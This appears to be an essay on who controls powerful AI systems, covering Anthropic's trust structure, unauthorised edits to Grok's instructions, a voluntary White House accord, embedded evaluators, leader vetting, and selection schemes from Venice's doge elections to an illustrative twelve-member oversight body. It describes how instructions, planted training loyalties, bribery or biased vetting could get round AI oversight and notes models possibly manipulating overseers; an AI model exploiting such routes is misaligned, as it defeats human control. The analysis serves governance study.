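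The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their successors. This keeps shareholders from packing the trust, but it also means nobody outside the trust can easily replace trustees who become careless or too friendly with the founders. loops also complained that Anthropic had not published the trust agreement, which might contain further rules on choosing trustees or directors.

The directors the trustees choose can have a financial stake in the company, even though the trustees can't. Reed Hastings, the co-founder of Netflix and the board's lead independent director, has stock units for 9,410 shares, worth about $780,000 at the offering price of $83. A charitable fund he set up expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of shares. He would not profit personally from the fund, but he might still want its investment to do well.

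Financial commitments could put pressure on the whole board. Anthropic has agreed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and $69.8 billion of that is due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). The company had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so the directors could afford to stop selling their best model for a short time, but a long pause would be much harder.

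In practice, the trust may protect Anthropic's mission from investors better than it protects the public from the founders. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders can overrule the trust if the employees, who have their own class of voting shares, side with them. He expects the trust to run Anthropic only after enough founders have left. OpenAI's board lost to an alliance of founders and staff in 2023, and a similar alliance at Anthropic would have a lawful way to win. That could protect the company from bad decisions by the trust, but it would help little if the founders were the problem and the staff still supported them.

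### Two changes to Grok

A company's leaders can also lose control of an AI system, because an engineer may be able to change it without anyone's consent. A model's standing instructions are a block of text that it receives before every conversation. Changing them takes minutes and requires no new training.

In February 2025 users found that someone had told Grok, xAI's chatbot, to ignore sources that accused Musk or President Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, who then led engineering at xAI, said an employee who had recently come from OpenAI had made the change without asking. xAI reversed it.

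Three months later Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa when asked about unrelated subjects such as baseball. According to xAI, somebody had bypassed the usual review at about 3.15 am on 14 May and changed Grok's instructions to make it give a particular answer on a political topic. Grok posted its replies on X, which hundreds of millions of people used.

xAI promised to publish Grok's instructions, to prevent employees from changing them without review, and to have staff monitor its answers around the clock. It did not name the person responsible. Musk had often posted about violence against white South Africans, so critics asked whether he had wanted the change, but no public evidence shows that he did. Since xAI investigated itself, outsiders have only its word that the change was unauthorised.

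Having a second person review changes makes it harder for one engineer to act alone, but protects less against a bad change that managers approve. In July 2025 Grok praised Hitler in public posts after xAI updated it, and the company apologised. Publishing Grok's instructions helped a little, because outsiders could read one telling it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. But publication can't reveal a secret loyalty planted through training, and it works only while the company publishes the instructions it really uses.

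### The White House accord

Leaders whom nobody inside the company can remove might still answer to outsiders. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord on controlling their most powerful AI. National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

- Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they could help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks.
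- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
- An outside auditor or evaluator tests the same controls independently.
- An independent committee of the board reads the reports and makes sure that managers act on them.

The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but it sets no penalties, puts no agency in charge of compliance and does not name the auditors. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and its board appoints the committee. At SpaceX and Meta, the committee members will be directors whom the controlling shareholder can replace. An auditor that wants its contract renewed also has a reason to soften its findings. Financial auditors have the same incentive, but they work under detailed standards and a regulator that can punish them.

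None of the agreed deadlines had arrived by early December 2026. After a meeting that month, Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reported that the companies had agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and would aim to have the board committees meet by then. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is also due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, 120 days after its creation on 4 October, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

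Even if every company meets its deadlines, the auditors will mainly look for models that misbehave. A model that favoured the chief executive on his orders could pass unless the auditors also compared its instructions and training data with its stated purpose.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Dario Amodei called for independent evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to accepting them, whatever its rivals did. Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same.

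An evaluator who works beside the engineers could notice things that an annual audit would miss, such as managers cutting a test short or an unexplained change to a model's instructions. But Anthropic chose its own evaluator, the nonprofit METR, and decides what METR's staff may see. They can report a problem but cannot stop a release or dismiss anyone. Neither company appears to have published a report by an embedded evaluator yet, so it is too early to know whether either would let an evaluator publish something seriously embarrassing.

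Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as confirming that the company will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the rest of the industry does too. The evaluators would therefore have no power to slow the race they were observing.

### Who vets the people at the top?

Directors and chief executives face some checks. Companies listed in the United States must disclose certain events from a director's or senior executive's past ten years, including bankruptcies, criminal convictions and findings that they broke securities law. Banks usually commission background checks on a company's leaders before they sell its shares. Anthropic and SpaceX went through this in 2026. But these checks protect investors from fraud and are mostly one-time reviews of the past. They don't cover a new debt, a drinking problem or a private approach from a foreign government.

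Directors also help choose one another. Anthropic's founders have most of the general votes, so it counts as a controlled company and is exempt from some of Nasdaq's rules on independent directors. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee that nominates directors, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* She may well choose good people, but she is one of the executives they would have to supervise.

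The WilmerHale review of Altman is the closest any of these companies has come to publicly investigating its own chief executive. It began only after the board had dismissed him and taken him back, and it examined that dispute rather than his general fitness to control a powerful AI. Nuclear weapons technicians undergo a yearly review, but there appears to be nothing comparable for the head of an AI company or the trustees and directors above him.

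Elon Musk has undergone government vetting because of his rocket company, SpaceX. He holds a Top Secret clearance for its government work, and after he smoked marijuana on a podcast in 2018, NASA ordered a review of the company's safety culture. The Wall Street Journal reported in December 2024 that SpaceX's lawyers had advised its executives not to seek a higher clearance for him, because he would face questions about his drug use and his contacts with foreign officials. If the government withdrew his current clearance, he would lose access to classified work but could still tell xAI's engineers what to put in Grok's instructions.

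## How could the people in charge of a powerful AI be chosen?

Most of the people who control AI companies gained control by founding them or by impressing the founders. Nobody compared them with other candidates for controlling a powerful AI. If a country gave a new body authority over a dominant AI, it would have to choose the body's members, and every known selection method keeps out some bad operators but lets in others.

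| Method | What it guards against best | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment, with confirmation by a second body | Obvious unfitness | Loyalty to whoever made the appointment |
| Election | Leaders whom nobody can remove | Ambitious people who campaign well |
| Professional certification | Incompetence | Bad motives |
| Lot | Ambition, and deals made before the draw | Incompetence, and pressure on members after the draw |
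| A mixture of these | Control of the whole process by one group | Control of its weakest stage |

### Appointment, election and certification

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, bases her model of appointment on the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, which oversees the US Energy Department's weapons sites. The president nominates up to five members, a majority of the Senate must confirm them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The law requires them to be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people.

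These rules would probably keep out a president's unqualified friend, but not a capable loyalist. They also do little to protect a member who later displeases the president. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members take office in much the same way. Hanson said the dismissal was without cause.

An election lets the public remove a leader, which matters most when the danger is that a legitimate leader will abuse his authority. But the operators of a dominant AI would do much of their work in secret, where voters couldn't judge it. Employees would see more of that work, but they might have a financial motive for keeping a chief executive, as some of OpenAI's staff did in 2023.

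Certification works for airline pilots because examiners agree on what a pilot must be able to do, but there is no such agreement on how to judge the risks of AI. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts in which most had not heard of basic ideas about catastrophic risk, and those who knew the ideas saw the danger differently from those who didn't. Whoever wrote the qualifying exam would therefore influence how cautious the successful candidates were.

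Choosing people by lottery is the only method here that gives no advantage to those who want power. But it also ignores talent, so it could give someone who can't understand the evidence authority over a dominant AI.

### How Venice chose its doge

From 1268 until the republic fell in 1797, the nobles of Venice's Great Council chose the doge in ten rounds that combined lots with votes. The doge served for life.

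| Round | Method | People chosen | Approvals each needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lot | 30 | None |
| 2 | Lot | 9 | None |
| 3 | Vote | 40 | 7 of 9 |
| 4 | Lot | 12 | None |
| 5 | Vote | 25 | 9 of 12 |
| 6 | Lot | 9 | None |
| 7 | Vote | 45 | 7 of 9 |
| 8 | Lot | 11 | None |
| 9 | Vote | 41 | 9 of 11 |
| 10 | Vote | The doge | 25 of 41 |

Fordham's *The Chronicles of Venice* describes how lots were drawn in the 1268 election. Each councillor took a ball of wax, and thirty of the balls had a slip of parchment inside. In later rounds, an eleven-year-old child drew the balls from a hat.

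When Venice chose its Doge, the use of lots meant nobody could know in advance which electors to bribe. The votes let each committee reject people it thought unfit, and the high thresholds stopped a bare majority from filling the next committee with its friends. Molinari (2018), in *How the Republic of Venice chose its Doge*, adds that no family could have two members on a committee and that a nominee's relatives could not vote. In the published version, Molinari (2020) notes that the Venetians also sequestered the voters.

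Mowbray and Gollmann (2007), in *Electing the Doge of Venice*, calculated how well this worked against bribery. Suppose a briber has bought a share *q* of a large electorate and everyone else supports one rival. The result then depends on how many of the nine electors left after the second round belong to the briber. With two or fewer, his candidate loses. With seven or more, his candidate wins, because seven approvals control the next vote. With three, four, five or six, his chance is about 20, 39, 61 or 80 per cent. Writing *aᵢ* for his chance with *i* electors:

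P(briber's candidate wins) = Σ *aᵢ* × C(9, *i*) × *qⁱ* × (1 − *q*)⁹⁻ⁱ, for *i* from 0 to 9

When an election uses lots, a candidate who has bought 60 per cent of the electorate wins 67 per cent of the time, whereas he would be certain to win a simple majority vote. But a candidate who has bought only 30 per cent still wins 19 per cent of the time, and he would have no chance in a majority vote. That is a bad trade-off when the winner gets sole control of a dominant AI. Lots are safer for filling a committee, where a lucky faction gets only a few seats.

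The Venetian rules also forced two factions to negotiate over names when neither had enough approvals to fill the next committee. Mowbray and Gollmann found that in an electorate of 480, this was more likely than not once the smaller faction had 138 supporters. They also describe a seven-round version that gives almost the same results, and suspect that the extra complexity of the Venetian procedure was partly meant to convince everyone that the nobles took the choice seriously.

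The easiest way to cheat was through the boy who drew the lots. By the fourteenth century, an official chose him by taking the first boy he saw after praying at St Mark's on election day. Plotters could have trained a boy and sent him where the official would see him first, though Mowbray and Gollmann give no example of anyone doing so.

Venice also drew its lots within a very small group. The 75 doges elected under these rules shared only 44 surnames, and 70 came from families that already sat on the Great Council in 1297. The procedure protected the nobles from one another but gave nobody else a say. Because the nobles did not trust selection alone, they gave the doge councillors he had not picked and made him sign an oath. According to History Walks Venice's *The Doge*, the oath grew from about a dozen pages to more than 300.

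### What a citizens' assembly can decide

Modern citizens' assemblies draw their members from the whole population. EPFL, a Swiss technical university, recently held one on AI with the University of Geneva. EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI* reports that 40 randomly selected people from French-speaking Switzerland agreed on 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and meaningful human control. The center says the Federal Statistical Office had first supplied 7,000 random addresses, balanced by sex and age, for people aged 16 and over.

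Forty residents are well placed to say which decisions a person should always make, because an engineer's preferences on that question deserve no extra weight. They would find it much harder to judge whether a new model had passed its safety tests. They could ask experts, but whoever picked the experts would then have a lot of influence.

The assembly only gave advice, so nobody had much reason to bribe or threaten its members. Its success is therefore weak evidence about how ordinary people would behave if they controlled a dominant AI. The sample may also not have been perfectly random, because people can decline an invitation and those who accept are probably more interested in AI than their neighbours. The University of Edinburgh's *Citizens’ assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* describes a proposal for a permanent assembly in Britain. Its members could build up experience, but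 lobbyists would also have longer to learn how to influence them.

### Two designs for a central AI project

Two reports from 2025 consider how the US government might run a single project to build the most advanced AI. In one, Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the government should run such a project, but proposes that a civilian board of technical experts oversee it and that Congress give the board the power to refuse.

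The engineers would have to show the board that a model was safe at four points: before starting to train it, after the first stage of training, before using it inside the project, and before giving it wider access. The board would need a supermajority to let them continue each time, but only a simple majority to decide less risky, reversible matters.

Stopping a training run would be much easier. Any technician who feared an imminent disaster could halt one through a duty officer, who would have no contact with the model in case it had learned to manipulate people. A longer pause would need approval from increasingly senior people, and finally from the board. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse accepts that a saboteur could misuse the technicians' power, but a short delay usually does less harm than a disaster.

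A worried engineer could also take a safety dispute to a three-person panel, ideally one outside her chain of command. She could send a representative to keep her name secret, and appeal if the panel ignored her concerns.

This design protects better against dangerous models than against dangerous leaders. Hastings-Woodhouse mostly leaves concentration of power out of her scope, although she wants a plan for stopping insiders who attempt a coup. The president would nominate the board that checked his own project. The board would also keep to technical safety as far as possible, so it would have little say over how he used a model it had found safe.

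For *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) interviewed more than 100 specialists on behalf of Gladstone AI, a company that advises on AI and national security. They want investigators to check where each employee's relatives live and where the employee has travelled, monitor employees' communications, and inspect their personal phones and laptops. They consider the ordinary Top Secret process too slow and suggest private background checks, which the government would then have to recognise.

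Harris and Harris would divide authority by subject. Leaders responsible for strategy, security and control of the AI would each have to approve a major decision, such as training a model that might be useful as a weapon. Once a model became persuasive enough, nobody would be allowed to question it alone. The overseers would speak directly to researchers, because dozens of people told Harris and Harris that some companies filter what the government learns. Much of the evidence in their report is anonymous and they have blacked out parts of the text, so outsiders can't easily check it.

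Harris and Harris admit they have not worked out how to control the people at the top. They ask how many leaders should have to approve a major decision, who should test the overseers for signs of duress or foreign influence, and how to remove a compromised leader without creating a removal power that someone else could corrupt. They recommend learning from the nuclear chain of command, but that chain does little to restrain the president.

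One of their proposals could make abuse easier. They want an executive order that lets companies fire people based on background checks without facing wrongful termination lawsuits. They also want strong protection for whistleblowers, but a manager who wanted to get rid of one could order a new background check.

### The Oppenheimer case

J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs and later advised the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC). In 1949 he and his fellow advisers opposed a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. The AEC suspended his security clearance in December 1953, and a three-man board heard his case in secret the following spring.

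Investigators had legitimate questions about Oppenheimer, who had been close to many communists before the war and admitted lying to security officers in 1943 about an approach on behalf of the Soviet Union. But the AEC had known most of this when it cleared him in 1947, and the new charges also covered his opposition to the hydrogen bomb. The board found him loyal and discreet, yet voted two to one against him, partly because he had shown too little enthusiasm for the bomb. The commissioners then voted four to one against him a day before his contract was due to expire, citing his character and associations instead.

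Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) and an old opponent of Oppenheimer, chose the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer. He also helped choose the board that heard it. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his lawyers and passed information to Strauss. The board read secret files that the AEC did not let those lawyers see.

In December 2022, 55 years after J. Robert Oppenheimer's death, Energy Secretary Jennifer Granholm annulled the 1954 decision to revoke his security clearance, because the Atomic Energy Commission had broken its own rules. By then, generations of government scientists had seen that an adviser could lose his clearance for giving unwelcome advice.

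### Who vets the vetters?

Written criteria and a hearing are not enough by themselves, since the US Atomic Energy Commission had both. The criteria also need to list what investigators may not count against someone, such as honest policy advice, lawful whistleblowing or refusing an improper order. Otherwise an official can describe almost any disagreement as a defect of character.

An appeal is useful only if the accused person can respond to the evidence. When the evidence is secret, a lawyer with a clearance should see all of it. The tribunal hearing the appeal should give written reasons by a fixed date, and the person should keep her pay until then. An AI project would need to set up its own tribunal, because US courts have mostly declined to judge the merits of clearance decisions since a Supreme Court ruling in 1988.

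Different people should investigate, present and decide a case, and the accuser should not be able to appoint or dismiss those who decide it. Strauss's influence over both the prosecution and the board is the clearest reason for this rule.

Somebody still has to vet the adjudicators. Another layer of vetters above them would need vetting too, so it may be better to have institutions check one another. For example, a vetting office could examine the auditors' finances, while the auditors reopened a random sample of the office's decisions, including approvals. Neither could dismiss the other, and both would report to the legislature. They could still collude, but a corrupt official would have to win over two institutions instead of one.

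### An illustrative body of twelve

The scheme below applies these ideas to a body with authority over a dominant AI. It is an untested illustration, with round numbers to keep the arithmetic simple. The body can approve, refuse or halt what the executives propose, but it can't give the AI orders of its own.

| Part of the scheme | Rule |
|---|---|
| Pool | Four groups of 60: experts named by scientific academies, judges and accident investigators named by the courts, people named by the legislature (half by the opposition), and citizens picked by lot |
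| Screening | An independent vetting office rejects up to 20 people in each group, under published criteria and with a right of appeal |
| Lot | A public draw picks three people from each group |
| Terms | Three years, with no second term; one member from each group leaves every year |
| Voting | Nine votes for anything irreversible, such as copying the model weights or changing whom the AI obeys; seven for other approvals; any three members can halt the system for 72 hours |
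| Logging | Three separate institutions keep copies of every proposal, vote and instruction; the hardware rejects instructions that lack approval |
| Removal | A tribunal can remove a member for listed causes, and a new draw from the same group fills the seat; neither the government nor the company can dismiss anyone |

**Bribery.** A briber who acts before the draw has to guess who will win a seat. Suppose he has bought 20 of the 60 people in every group, and the vetting office rejects 20 from each group without knowing whom he has bought. The chance that exactly *i* of a group's three members belong to him is:

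P(*i* of 3) = C(20, *i*) × C(40, 3 − *i*) ÷ C(60, 3)

With the four groups combined, he has a 0.33 per cent chance of getting the nine seats he needs to approve anything he likes. But he has a 61 per cent chance of getting at least four, which is enough to block an irreversible act, and he could then hold up a necessary decision until someone paid him.

After the draw he knows all twelve names. He must win over nine particular people, any of whom might report him. If each is as likely to report him as not, the chance that all nine stay silent is 1 in 512. Threats against their families could improve his odds. The Venetian electors dispersed once they had chosen a doge, but this body's members would be exposed to pressure for three years. The vetting office would therefore have to keep checking their finances, and the state would have to protect them.

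A president who controlled the nominations for two groups could fill six seats, enough to block irreversible acts but not to approve anything. With three groups, he would have nine seats and the scheme would have failed. The scheme therefore depends on courts, academies and an opposition that he doesn't already control.

The vetting office is an easier target. Suppose a third of the people in each group are the president's allies, and the office rejects 20 of his opponents from each. His allies then make up half of those who remain, and their chance of winning at least nine seats rises from 0.33 per cent to 6.7 per cent. The draw would still be fair, so people who watched only the draw would notice nothing. The auditors would have to compare the rejected candidates with the approved ones to detect the bias.

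Nine of the twelve members might collude to run the AI for their own benefit. Four members leave every year and only three would be outside the plot, so at least one plotter would have to leave at the next rotation. The rest would then lack the nine votes they need unless they recruited a newcomer. To stop the plotters from abolishing rotation before then, any change to the body's rules should require a vote of the legislature and take effect only after two years. Rotation would come too late if the plotters had already copied the weights, though they might be identified from the logs.

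In an emergency where the AI itself is the danger, three members can stop it without waiting for the rest, and the engineers on duty should be able to stop it sooner. Acting quickly is harder when the country needs the AI, perhaps to repair hospital systems during a cyberattack. If each member is independently out of reach 10 per cent of the time, the body would fail to gather nine votes about 1 time in 39, and seven votes about 1 time in 1,800. A disaster could cut off many members at once, which would make both failures more likely.

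Seven votes could therefore be enough to approve defensive acts on a short list that the legislature had agreed in advance. Each approval would expire after 24 hours unless nine members voted to renew it. The list could never include copying the weights or changing whom the AI obeys, because a government might declare a false emergency to do either.
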